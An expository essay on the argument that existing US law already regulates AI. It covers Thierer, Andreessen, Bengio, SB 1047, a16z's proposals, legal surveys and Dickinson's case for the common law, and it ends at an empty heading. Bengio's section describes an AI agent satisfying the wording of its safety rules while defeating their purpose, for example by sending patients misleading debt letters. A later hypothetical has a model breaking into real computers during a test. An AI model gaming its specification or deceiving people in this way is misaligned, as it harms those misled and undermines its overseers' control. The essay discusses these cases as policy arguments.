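# The argument that existing law already regulates AI

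## The laws that already apply to AI, and Thierer's case for relying on them (to 2023)

In 2023 the United States had no general statute on artificial intelligence, but older law covered fraud, discrimination, carelessness and dangerous products, and most of it applied whatever tool the wrongdoer used. Opponents of new AI legislation concluded that AI was already regulated and that lawmakers could mostly leave it alone. They opposed AI-specific regimes, meaning laws or agencies whose duties apply because a product is AI, such as a rule that developers must test a model or get a license before releasing it. They preferred technology-neutral law, which forbids conduct or harm regardless of the tool. Adam Thierer, a technology-policy analyst in Washington, made a detailed early case for this view, and the investor Marc Andreessen later made a blunter one.

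Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The conduct people fear from AI, such as fraud, discrimination and the sale of unsafe products, is already unlawful.
2. The law makes no exception for conduct that involves AI.
3. Remedies after the fact deter careless firms and compensate their victims well enough.
4. Rules written for AI in particular would add cost and little protection.

If all four premises hold, lawmakers should enforce existing law and write nothing new. But a law can cover a harm without preventing or repairing it, just as a speed limit covers every driver on a road that the police never visit. So someone can accept that AI harms are unlawful, with no exemption for the technology, and still think premise 3 is false.

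Premise 3 concerns ex post rules, the remedies that apply after harm occurs, such as a lawsuit or a fine. Ex ante rules apply before any harm, as when a company must prove a drug safe before selling it. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell named four factors that determine when ex post rules are enough: whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might do, whether its victims would actually sue, and what each system costs to run.

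A company has less reason to prevent harm when its victims are unlikely to sue. Suppose each software error costs one victim $2,000, and one victim in twenty finds out and recovers that amount in court. The company expects to pay $100 per error, so it gains nothing by spending more than that to prevent one, even though spending up to $2,000 would benefit society overall. Inability to pay also weakens the incentive. A startup with $1 million in assets has no more to lose from a $50 million judgment than from a $1 million one. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof.

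Regulation may still be the worse choice, since a regulator may understand the risk less well than the company does. In a formal companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that neither system alone reduces risk by the right amount and that using both is generally better. He also thought it broadly sensible that existing practice leaves typical accidents to liability and uses direct regulation for serious hazards to health and the environment. The choice for AI therefore depends largely on whether its harms are more like typical accidents or those serious hazards.

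### Which law does what

An example helps distinguish the bodies of law. Suppose a landlord buys an AI tool that scores rental applicants. The vendor advertises it as accurate and free of bias. But it rejects one woman because it matched her to a stranger's eviction record, and it rejects Black applicants far more often than white applicants with the same rent history.

Civil rights law is the closest fit. The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination in renting. A plaintiff can prove discrimination by showing intent, for instance that the landlord asked the vendor to screen out a race, or by showing disparate impact, which means the practice has unequal effects that the landlord can't justify. Disparate impact usually matters more with software, because a model can infer race from zip codes without anyone intending it. The Justice Department, the housing department and rejected applicants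 can all bring cases. The mistaken eviction record falls under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires companies that compile reports on people to take reasonable steps to make them accurate. A landlord who turns someone down because of such a report must tell her so.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, regulates the advertising. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A false claim that a tool is free of bias is deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that its benefits do not outweigh. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, but state attorneys general enforce similar state statutes, many of which also let consumers sue.

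Tort law, made mostly by judges, allows an injured person to sue for compensation. In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers answer for defective products, and two kinds of defect matter most for AI. A product has a design defect if it was unsafe as planned, typically because a safer design was available at a reasonable cost. A failure to warn occurs when the maker knew or should have known of a danger and did not disclose it. Product liability would do little for the rejected tenant, because courts generally reserve it for bodily injury and property damage, and her harm was being denied an apartment. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, adds that product liability differs from state to state and that disclaimers and contract terms have traditionally shielded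 software vendors from liability to end users, though this may be changing.

Some agencies can also have a product taken off the market or repaired. NHTSA, the highway safety agency, has this recall power over cars, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over medical devices, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission over most household goods. No agency can recall a tenant-scoring service. The closest equivalent is the FTC's practice, which AI Now also describes, of making companies delete algorithms trained on illegally collected data.

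The last group is the sector regulators, where the phrase "existing law" can mislead because some of the rules require permission in advance. Under a long-standing ex ante rule, the FDA reviews some medical software before anyone may sell it, and it can demand clinical studies for the riskiest products. Relying on existing law therefore includes relying on this kind of regulation in the sectors where Congress chose it.

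At least three federal statutes apply to the tenant tool, but the woman may still recover nothing. Her rejection letter will not show how the tool scored other applicants, and nobody can demonstrate a disparate impact without those records. She would have to suspect discrimination, find a lawyer and sue before she could see the evidence of it.

### Thierer's case, 2014 to 2023

Thierer's argument about AI grew out of a more general theory. In *Permissionless Innovation*, written at the market-oriented Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Thierer (2014) asked whether inventors must get officials' permission before they develop and deploy something new. Under the precautionary principle, they must first prove that it will do no harm. Permissionless innovation lets them go ahead unless someone makes a compelling case that it will cause serious harm, and problems "can be addressed later."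 His examples included driverless cars, wearable devices and internet-connected household objects.

Thierer's main reason was opportunity cost. People see the injuries a dangerous product causes but don't miss a useful product that never appeared. One of his cases was Free World Dialup, an internet telephone service that sought approval from the communications regulator before launch on the advice of its American lawyers. The regulator took 18 months to rule in its favor. Skype, whose foreign founders didn't wait for approval, gained a two-year head start, and Free World Dialup eventually closed. The story comes from the company's former counsel, and firms fail for many reasons, but the case shows how even a favorable ruling can come too late.

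The book did not reject regulation altogether. On whether we need some, Thierer wrote, "Yes, of course we do." He wanted officials to turn first to existing remedies, and his list included most of those that would reappear in the AI debate: tort suits and class actions, property law, contract law and Section 5. Tort law appealed to him because it makes firms pay for the damage their products do without requiring them to get permission to sell those products. He also stressed that the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness excludes "trivial or merely speculative harms." That exclusion is a virtue to a critic of precaution, but it also limits what Section 5 can do about AI, because it is hard to distinguish legally between a disaster that has not happened yet and one that never will.

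Thierer discussed the idea in September 2015 on the podcast of a16z, Andreessen's venture capital firm. He mentioned the discussion on the blog Technology Liberation Front in 2016, when the second edition of *Permissionless Innovation* came out.

By 2023 he had moved to the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, and applied the same default to AI. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, Thierer (2023) argued that the law should treat algorithms as innocent until proven guilty. He contrasted broadcasting and telephones, where new entrants faced many licenses and controls, with computing, which was "born free." Steve Jobs and Bill Gates needed no permit to sell a computer or a program, but the common law and consumer protection law always applied to them. He pointed to the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, as an example of what AI-specific rules would cost. The European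 Commission itself estimated that the required quality management system would cost a company roughly $193,000 to $330,000 to set up and $71,400 a year to maintain. Those figures support the half of premise 4 that says AI-specific rules cost money, but they don't measure how much protection the rules provide.

In the same study, Thierer warned of a patchwork of state and local AI rules. A year later, in *White House Overreach on AI*, Thierer (2024) asked Congress for the usual solution, preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Preemption complicates his larger argument because tort law and much consumer protection law are state law. A statute that displaced too much state law would remove remedies he was relying on.

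### The list in Study 283

The full inventory appeared in April 2023 in R Street Policy Study 283, *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (Thierer 2023). Most of the study is about what Thierer calls soft law, meaning voluntary codes, technical standards and audits that nobody can enforce in court. He treats existing hard law as a backstop for harms that soft law fails to stop. This is more modest than the four-premise argument, which relies on existing law alone.

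Thierer's list has six parts. The first four are consumer protection law, recall powers, the common law of negligence and product liability, and property and contract law, including trespass law, which already covers intrusive drones. The fifth is insurance, because he argues that insurers' demands have already pushed companies to improve their cybersecurity. The last part gathers older statutes and agencies: the Civil Rights Act, the Americans with Disabilities Act and the Fair Housing Act on discrimination, several privacy laws for health, financial and children's data, and state "Peeping Tom" laws. He adds that Congress could adjust these laws if new or persistent problems appeared.

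The best example on the list is Tesla. By Thierer's account, NHTSA mandated a recall of the company's "full self-driving" system in February 2023 and required a wireless software update to more than 300,000 vehicles. This didn't require a new AI law, but it did depend on an agency that Congress had created for one class of machine, with its own investigators and recall statute. Most AI products have no such agency. The order also came after the software was already in those vehicles, so it limited a danger the public already faced.

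Thierer also uses driverless cars to show the harm of requiring permission first. In 2016 NHTSA considered requiring approval before such vehicles could be sold, as is done for aircraft. Aircraft certification typically takes three to five years, and for the Boeing 787 it took 200,000 hours of government staff time over eight years. The Department of Transportation instead turned to guidance full of things that manufacturers "should consider." If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, as Thierer says most experts expect, then years of delay would have led to more deaths. The argument is strong where a new product replaces something known to be deadly, but weaker for a tenant-scoring tool, because delay there means that landlords keep reading applications themselves.

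Thierer concedes that some ex ante constraints on algorithms "may eventually become more necessary", but he argues that officials should try the available remedies first and set the default close to full permission. He doesn't doubt that common-law liability will reach AI, but he worries about "whether it will impose too great a burden" in such a litigious country. Both concerns are reasonable, but if lawmakers reduced that burden by limiting lawsuits, they would weaken the deterrent that is supposed to make new rules unnecessary.

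Shorter versions of the list soon circulated. In 2023 NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, put the argument into a table.

| Harm from AI | What already covers it, according to NetChoice |
|---|---|
| Bias in hiring, lending and housing | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; state administrative or banking offices |
| Bias in policing and sentencing | U.S. Sentencing Commission |
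| Deceptive marketing and securities information | Securities and Exchange Commission, FTC, state financial regulators |
| Theft of intellectual property | Copyright law and civil lawsuits |
| Defamation and deepfakes | Civil suits and state revenge porn laws |

The pairings are loose. The employment commission has no authority over housing, and the Sentencing Commission writes guidelines for federal judges and does not supervise the police. The American Enterprise Institute post *AI's Automatic Stabilizers* (2024) later reduced Thierer's six categories to a slogan: "Even if Congress does nothing, AI will still get regulated."

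### Regulators who agreed, and wanted more

Regulators at the time agreed with Thierer that existing law covers AI. In April 2023 the heads of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the FTC declared that their powers apply to automated systems as they do to any other practice. Chopra, Clarke and colleagues gave examples in *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*. The Justice Department had told a federal court that the Fair Housing Act applies to algorithmic tenant screening. The CFPB had told lenders that they cannot defend a violation of credit law by saying their model is too complex to explain. The statement interpreted existing law and, according to its closing note, created no new obligations.

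Critics of the industry also agreed. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, former FTC officials writing for AI Now, held that the FTC could act on AI without new legislation, according to AI Now Institute's *Experts Say AI Poses Extinction Level of Risk*. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said, "There is no AI exception to the laws on the books," as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Congress Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. Her May 2023 essay was headed "We Must Regulate A.I.," but Epstein Becker Green's *When Innovation Outpaces Regulation* describes it as largely a plan for using powers the FTC already had.

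However, the FTC had already looked beyond case-by-case enforcement. Its *Commercial Surveillance and Data Security ANPR* (2022), a notice that opens the way to a formal rule, asked the public whether companies' handling of personal data called for new rules on top of Section 5. The FTC explained, as the law firm Cooley reported, that it could not fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 in this field, and that its enforcement abilities were "insufficient." With a specific rule, it could seek up to $46,517 per violation, according to *FTC Rulemaking on Commercial Surveillance & Data Security*, a guide from the privacy group EPIC. A tenant-screening vendor that lied about its product in 2023 was breaking the law, and the FTC could order it to stop, but a company that expects no fine for a first offense has less reason to check its claims beforehand.

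Rohit Chopra, the CFPB's director, gave a different reason: people cannot enforce the law against conduct they cannot see. *Director Chopra's Prepared Remarks on the Interagency Enforcement Policy Statement* cites an analysis of 2 million mortgage applications in which algorithms were 80 percent more likely to deny Black families than white families with similar finances. Mortgage companies had replied that the researchers lacked some of the data that went into the algorithms. That may be right as a statistical point, but Chopra answered that the missing data was the problem, since the companies held it and neither applicants nor regulators could check the result. He also said that civil rights law has no exemption for new technology, and announced that the CFPB would propose rules requiring basic safeguards against discrimination in automated home valuation.

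## "Already illegal" and "regulate use, not development": Andreessen, Bengio and a16z (2023 to 2026)

In June 2023, two months after Thierer's inventory came out, Marc Andreessen made the argument in a few sentences of *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay for his firm a16z. He granted that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. But hacking into the Pentagon, stealing from a bank and creating a bioweapon are already crimes, and he knew of no proposed bad use of AI "that's not already illegal." If somebody identified a new one, he wrote, "we ban that use." He wanted officials to focus on preventing such crimes, partly by using AI for defense, and to prosecute any they failed to prevent.

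The claim is about people who misuse AI. Andreessen had already dismissed the idea that a system might turn on people by itself, arguing that AI is code that people own and control and that it has no goals. He therefore never considered which law would apply to harm that nobody intended.

### The Take It Down Act as a test

Fake sexual images of real people are a fair test of Andreessen's claim because the abuse was already familiar when he wrote. Face-swapped pornography had been spreading online since 2017. Virginia made sharing it a crime in 2019 and several states followed, but many did not, and no federal statute made it a crime simply to publish such an image of an adult. In August 2024 California's legislature was still considering a bill to extend the state's "revenge porn" offense to deepfakes, as state senator Scott Wiener told a member of Congress in *Response to Your Letter Regarding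 California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). Some victims could sue for defamation or invasion of privacy, but only if they could identify who had posted the image and afford a lawyer.

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or a realistic computer-made fake. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC enforces that duty and can seek a fine for a first violation, which it generally can't do under Section 5 alone.

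The Act refutes Andreessen's claim about the law in 2023, but it is consistent with his advice about what to do next. Congress banned a harmful use and imposed no license or testing rule on the companies that make image generators. Only the removal duty goes further than he proposed, since it binds platforms that neither made nor posted the image. But this approach was slow. More than seven years passed between the first wave of deepfakes and the federal ban, and because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, nobody can be prosecuted under the Act for publishing a fake before May 2025.

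Other opponents of AI regulation had noticed the gap. NetChoice argued in *Flicking the Kill Switch on California's AI Leadership* (2024) that AI tools already had to comply with a wide range of laws, but it also asked lawmakers to punish nonconsensual deepfake pornography. That position is easier to defend than Andreessen's because it involves checking whether existing law covers each harm.

### Bengio's reply

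Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, published a longer reply, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, in July 2024. One part addresses readers who think that companies will design only well-behaved AI and that existing laws are sufficient. Bengio was mainly concerned with future systems more capable than people, rather than with tools such as tenant-scoring software.

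He first argues that profit and safety can diverge, as they did for fossil fuel companies and for the makers of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960. Developers may also deceive themselves. When nobody knows how large a risk is, they can easily decide that they will find a good enough solution in time.

Bengio wrongly dates the thalidomide case to before the FDA existed, but the correct history supports his argument. The law already required the FDA to review the safety of new drugs, and its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide. The drug injured roughly 10,000 children worldwide, while the FDA counted 17 cases in the United States. Review before sale largely spared the country, whereas lawsuits elsewhere could only compensate people already harmed.

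Society passes laws to deal with conflicts between profit and public safety, Bengio argues, and companies hire lawyers to get around them. An AI smarter than the best legal team would probably find more loopholes, both in the law and in its own instructions. Developers give a system a main goal, G, and a safety specification, S, which lists in ordinary language what it must not do. If the system can easily achieve G under every reasonable reading of S, nothing goes wrong. If it can't, it has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it will likely find a reading of S that follows the wording but defeats the purpose.

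Suppose a clinic tells an AI agent to collect 20 percent more from patients with overdue bills (G) and never to send them a false statement (S). Polite reminders will be enough if many patients simply forgot to pay, but if most of them have no money, the agent may write letters that are true sentence by sentence but make people believe they are about to lose their homes. The clinic would then tighten S, just as legislatures amend a statute after a company has exploited it. Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to make such corrections with a superintelligent system, because one exploited loophole might do irreversible damage. He also writes that legislation, regulatory agencies and treaties take many years to put in place, while nobody knows when such systems will arrive.

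The point about profit counts against relying on existing law, because it challenges the premise that remedies after the fact deter companies well enough. The point about slow lawmaking does not apply to tort law or fraud law, which are already in force, but it does count against Andreessen's fallback, since a ban passed after a new weapon is first used comes too late for the victims.

The loophole argument applies to any law, including a new one. An AI safety statute is also written in ordinary language, so a system that could evade Section 5 could presumably evade it too. Older law may even be harder to evade, because negligence law requires reasonable care and a judge can call a clever evasion unreasonable. A detailed list of duties gives the judge less room. But courts need someone left to sue and something left to repair, so the open-ended standard loses its advantage in the cases that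 worry Bengio most. His argument from G and S supports research on controlling AI, and caution in building it, more than it supports any particular statute. A statute could still help by requiring the developer, which is an ordinary company, to test for this behavior before release.

### SB 1047

Bengio supported a bill of that kind in the summer of 2024. Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 would have covered AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train, along with some expensive modified versions of them. The final text, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces, set duties at several stages:

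- Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and adopt a written safety protocol with a testing procedure.
- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm," keep records of the tests and take reasonable care to install safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
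- Afterward, it had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or other harms of similar gravity. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. If that computation cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and then $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages. The bill protected employees who reported dangers and left all other law in force.

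Bengio defended SB 1047 twice in August. He first joined Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell in calling the bill "the bare minimum." Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) said that dangerous AI systems faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops or hairdressers. That is plausible for rules that apply before any harm occurs, since a sandwich shop needs a permit and gets inspected, but tort law and consumer protection law apply to both AI companies and sandwich shops. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, an op-ed that Wiener's office helped arrange, Bengio (2024) said that society does not let drug, aerospace or food companies "grade their own homework." The comparison fits SB 1047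 awkwardly because, as he acknowledged in the same piece, the bill relied on developers to assess their own risks, and it required nobody's approval before release.

In a letter to Wiener by its chief legal officer, Jai Ramaswamy, a16z (2024) called SB 1047 "unnecessary" because federal law already makes it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. It argued that adding a law aimed at AI would bring "little marginal benefit" and many costs. But the existing statutes punish the attacker and don't require a developer to check whether its model can explain how to make a bioweapon. SB 1047 would have placed duties on the company whose model helped the attacker.

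Tort law could have filled that gap, but each side made an argument about it that undercut its own position. Wiener, who wanted to reassure startups that his bill added little, wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) that anyone harmed could already sue any developer, large or small, and that the bill's liability was far narrower. Ramaswamy answered that developers' liability under existing tort law "is limited," because software usually comes with a contract and courts often bar negligence claims for purely financial loss when a contract governs the matter. If Ramaswamy was right, a16z had weakened its claim that the bill was unnecessary, since a developer with little to fear from lawsuits has less reason to test its models. After the bill's defeat, Wiener complained in a statement from the California State Senate that developers faced "no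 binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers," which is compatible with his earlier statement only if he meant duties that apply before harm occurs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power, although smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting. He did not argue that existing law was enough, and he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower successor that relies mostly on transparency and incident reporting.

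### Perault's case for regulating use

Newsom's objection about high-risk settings was close to a principle that a16z soon made central. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, published in January 2025, the firm's head of AI policy, Matt Perault, argued that governments have long regulated how people use technology, not how companies build it. A person who hurts someone with a hammer is liable, Perault (2025) wrote, but no separate legal regime tells manufacturers how to make hammers. Lawmakers also didn't regulate TCP/IP, the protocol that carries data between computers on the internet, but anyone who used the internet to break the law remained liable. He wanted AI law to work the same way, punishing fraud or civil rights violations committed with AI but not regulating how models are trained.

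Perault's examples show that criminals remain responsible for their crimes, but not that the maker's choices never matter. If the head of a badly designed hammer flies off and injures a carpenter, the carpenter can sue the manufacturer under product liability law. TCP/IP also differs from an AI model because it only carries the data that people send, whereas a model can write something or take an action that its user never requested.

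His history also omits products whose design the government reviews before sale. The FDA must approve a new drug, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new airliner. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, had offered a reason to treat AI differently. He compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Nobody can judge a blender's safety by examining its motor, so he thought regulators should look at applications.

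That is a better argument than the hammer, because a general-purpose model lacks the stated purpose that a drug can be tested against, but it isn't conclusive. The FAA certifies aircraft engines separately from the aircraft, after tests that include firing birds into them. This works because an engine has one job and engineers know the main ways it can fail. Perault's appeal to tradition doesn't settle whether lawmakers can regulate models before release, which depends a good deal on whether anyone can design a comparable test for them.

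Perault's economic argument is about startups, which a16z funds and calls "Little Tech." Perault argues that rules on development could leave the market to a few big firms, because startups can't assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance as large companies can. Compliance costs of $1 million would take a tenth of a startup's $10 million budget but a negligible share of Google's. Exempting smaller developers would remove much of this problem, and SB 1047's $100 million threshold was meant to exempt them. Ramaswamy had replied that many young AI companies raise more than $100 million and that the bill also covered modified copies of large models.

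Perault wrote that prosecutors might need technical training and that agencies might need money and better ways to share information. He expanded on this a week later in Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges* (2025), a podcast interview in which he called model regulation "a bank shot" at consumer protection and said that enforcers need staff time and expertise to build a case a judge will accept. This is a concession, because if agencies lack those resources, existing law protects people less than a list of statutes suggests. His list of acts for which a criminal is liable with or without AI included sharing intimate images without consent, but federal criminal law did not cover faked images until four months later.

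He also allowed for new law if it addresses a risk supported by evidence and its benefits exceed its costs. In the interview he said it was "not evident" that existing law was insufficient. In January 2026, he, Ramaswamy and their colleague Martin Casado restated the condition in a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* They would delay development rules until people better understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to what criminals can already do with other tools.

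Developers hold much of the evidence, a problem Chopra had also raised about mortgage algorithms. SB 1047 would have required developers to run tests and keep the results. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* partly addresses the problem by proposing a federal office to test what AI can do in areas such as biological weapons and evading human control, but it doesn't require companies to submit their models. It accepts some AI-specific duties, including a short public fact sheet for powerful base models and warnings to minors that a chatbot isn't human. By then a16z was no longer arguing simply that existing law is enough. It also wanted Congress, not the states, to write any rules on development, as Perault (2025) had proposed in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*.

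The firm would also change existing liability law, mostly in developers' favor. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* recommends presuming that the user, not the developer, is liable for what a model produces on request. It asks lawmakers to consider caps on damages and a deadline for lawsuits that runs from a product's release, and it asks courts to make each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. Suppose a scam costs a victim $10 million, and a jury assigns 80 percent of the fault to a penniless user and 20 percent to the developer. Where the law lets the victim collect everything from either defendant, the developer may owe the full $10 million. Under a16z's rule, the developer would owe $2 million and the victim would lose the rest. That may be fairer to the developer, but like any limit on lawsuits, it weakens the deterrent.

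### Harm during testing

A rule that covers only the use of AI may miss harm that happens before any customer has the model. Suppose a developer tests how well its new model can hack. It tells the model the targets are simulated, but a configuration error has connected the test to the internet, and the model breaks into another company's computers.

Andreessen listed hacking among the things that are already crimes, but this case has no criminal of the kind he imagined. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal statute a16z had cited against SB 1047, generally applies to someone who intentionally enters a computer without authorization or intentionally damages one. Employees who meant to attack a simulated target would have a strong defense. The model can't be a defendant, because it isn't a legal person. Victims can sue under the statute only over a violation, and it expressly excludes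 claims for negligent software design.

Negligence is the more promising claim. It doesn't require intent or a sale, and Wiener wrote in his 2024 letter that it was available against any developer whose model causes harm. A company that connected a hacking test to the live internet by mistake might well have failed to take reasonable care. Recovering money could still be hard if the victim's only loss was the cost of investigating the break-in. California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that local businesses could not recover purely financial losses from a utility after a huge gas leak, even though they had no contract with it. Strict product liability, which doesn't require carelessness, is less likely to help. As Ramaswamy's letter noted in a footnote, the leading summary of American product law applies it to companies that sell or distribute a defective product, which leaves out a model still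 in the laboratory.

The example also blurs the line between use and development. Testing is part of development, but here the developer is also the user, so even under a16z's presumption of user liability, the developer would be presumed liable. That would settle whom to blame afterward, but preventing the break-in would take safeguards during testing, which a rule limited to customers' use of AI doesn't require.

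SB 1047 would have covered some of this. Its security and shutdown duties applied before training began, although several later duties exempted a developer's own reasonable evaluations. The bill also addressed the problem of intent. According to the text in AGORA, critical harm included damage by a model acting with little human supervision if the same conduct "would, if committed by a human," be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. No one would therefore have had to show that the software itself had a guilty mind. But the clause applied only to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, so a smaller break-in would at most have triggered the 72-hour report, and only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

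## Tests of coverage: legal surveys, court cases and the limits of liability (2024 to 2026)

Lawyers can check part of the coverage claim by taking one harm at a time and asking which law forbids it. *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?* (Babwah Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera, 2025) does this for five areas of consumer life. The survey appeared on the legal website Lawfare in September 2025, when Congress seemed ready to reconsider a moratorium on state AI laws. In each area, it identifies harms that existing law covers and questions that the law leaves open.

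| Area | Harm that existing law covers | Gap or open question |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | Tenant screening that discriminates | Software that raises rents when nobody can prove that landlords agreed to raise them |
| Employment | Hiring tools that discriminate by race, sex, disability or age | Whether workers can see, correct or delete the data their employers use with AI |
| Insurance | Intentional discrimination by race, religion or national origin | Discrimination through other data that reveal those traits |
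| Lending | Denying credit without giving specific reasons | General consumer statutes require no audit before a model does harm |
| Information | Fraud and, in about a dozen states, lies about when or where to vote | Most other political falsehoods, which the First Amendment protects |

The clearest gap is in insurance. Even if a state forbids insurers to charge people more because of their religion, a pricing model that isn't given anyone's religion could still infer it from where people live and what they buy. Most states don't prohibit this, and most of their laws cover only intentional discrimination, which is hard to show when nobody can explain how the model set a price. Babwah Brennen and colleagues also found no law requiring insurers to test such models for accuracy.

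But an insurer could do the same thing with a spreadsheet. Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute argued that when AI exposes a gap like this, the fault lies with the law, not the tool. *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (Lyons, 2025) says legislators should hold organizations to the same rules whether a person or a machine made the decision. A ban on proxy discrimination by any method would fit that principle, but it would still be a new law. The insurance gap therefore weakens the case for passing no new laws, but not the case for keeping laws technology-neutral.

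Rent-setting software is a harder case. Many landlords give data to the same vendor and follow its recommendations, so rents can rise together even if the landlords never speak to each other. The Biden administration estimated that this cost renters in the affected units an average of $70 a month in 2023, or $3.8 billion in total. Antitrust law forbids competitors to fix prices, but plaintiffs often have to prove an agreement. The Justice Department sued the vendor RealPage and proposed a settlement in November 2025, so the court did not have to decide what counts as an agreement when prices are coordinated through software. San Francisco, Philadelphia and Jersey City have restricted such software directly.

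New legislation would do less for the information environment, because an AI-specific statute faces the same constitutional limit as any other. By mid-2025, 26 states had laws on deepfakes in election messages, but a federal judge had blocked California's ban as a violation of free speech.

The survey provides no evidence about the disasters that SB 1047 addressed. It treats AI-assisted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as "beyond the scope of consumer protection." Most of the tools in the survey also do one job, such as scoring tenants, and *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) argues that such tools are easier to evaluate than general-purpose models.

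### Dickinson's case for the common law

In *Law Proofing the Future*, published in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*, University of Nebraska law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) defended existing law on the ground that general duties such as reasonable care adapt to new technology better than statutes written for it. He argued that legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general." He thinks legislators know too little about where a technology is going and that large companies shape the rules legislators write. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, for example, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there.

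One of his historical examples is the elevator. Nineteenth-century courts handled elevator accidents with ordinary negligence law, but legislatures added detailed rules anyway. Minnesota required licensed attendants, though only in cities of more than 50,000 people. The example is less one-sided than he makes it, because other statutes, cited in a footnote, required safety clutches and automatic doors. Those rules were also specific to elevators, and they look sensible.

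Defamation by chatbots is a better example for Dickinson. The law has never required that a person compose the false statement. A Georgia court allowed a libel claim against a phone company whose directory misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear," as "Get it in rear." The defendant must have published a damaging falsehood and been at fault, which usually means at least negligent. Dickinson concludes that an AI developer is liable if a better design would have prevented the falsehood, or if the developer learns of the error and keeps publishing it despite a chance to correct it.

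A Georgia court decided such a case in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, finding that the journalist had not believed the claim, that OpenAI had warned users about errors, and that Walters had not shown negligence. The judge needed no AI statute, as Dickinson would expect. But if warnings and ordinary care usually defeat such claims, defamation law will give developers only a modest incentive to improve accuracy.

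Accidents without an identifiable mistake put more strain on the law. Suppose a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hits another car. The cause might be the code, the training data or an interaction between several systems, and perhaps nobody can tell which. Dickinson lists several possible responses:

- Courts can leave the loss with the victim, who may have insurance.
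- They can make the manufacturer pay without proof of fault, as they already do when a product leaves the factory with a flaw.
- They can presume negligence when an accident normally happens only through carelessness, so that the manufacturer has to prove it took care.
- They can compare the AI's record with that of everyone who does the same task, as the law professor Mihailis Diamantis has proposed.

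Under Diamantis's test, an AI is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all the people and AI systems doing the task. Suppose human drivers cause 5 injuries per million trips and make 80 percent of the trips, while AI systems cause 2 on average and make the rest. The weighted average is 4.4, so a self-driving car that causes 3 passes. Once AI systems make 80 percent of the trips, the average falls to 2.6 and the same car fails. The standard tightens as the technology improves, and no legislature has to update it.

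However, these options affect safety very differently. If the victim bears the loss, the manufacturer saves nothing by preventing accidents, whereas under strict liability it pays for every one. A company deciding today how much to spend on safety has to guess which rule a court will choose years later, and courts in different states may choose differently. Dickinson shows that judges could adapt tort law to AI, but the case against new rules also depends on liability deterring companies while the law is still unsettled.

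### Chatbots in court

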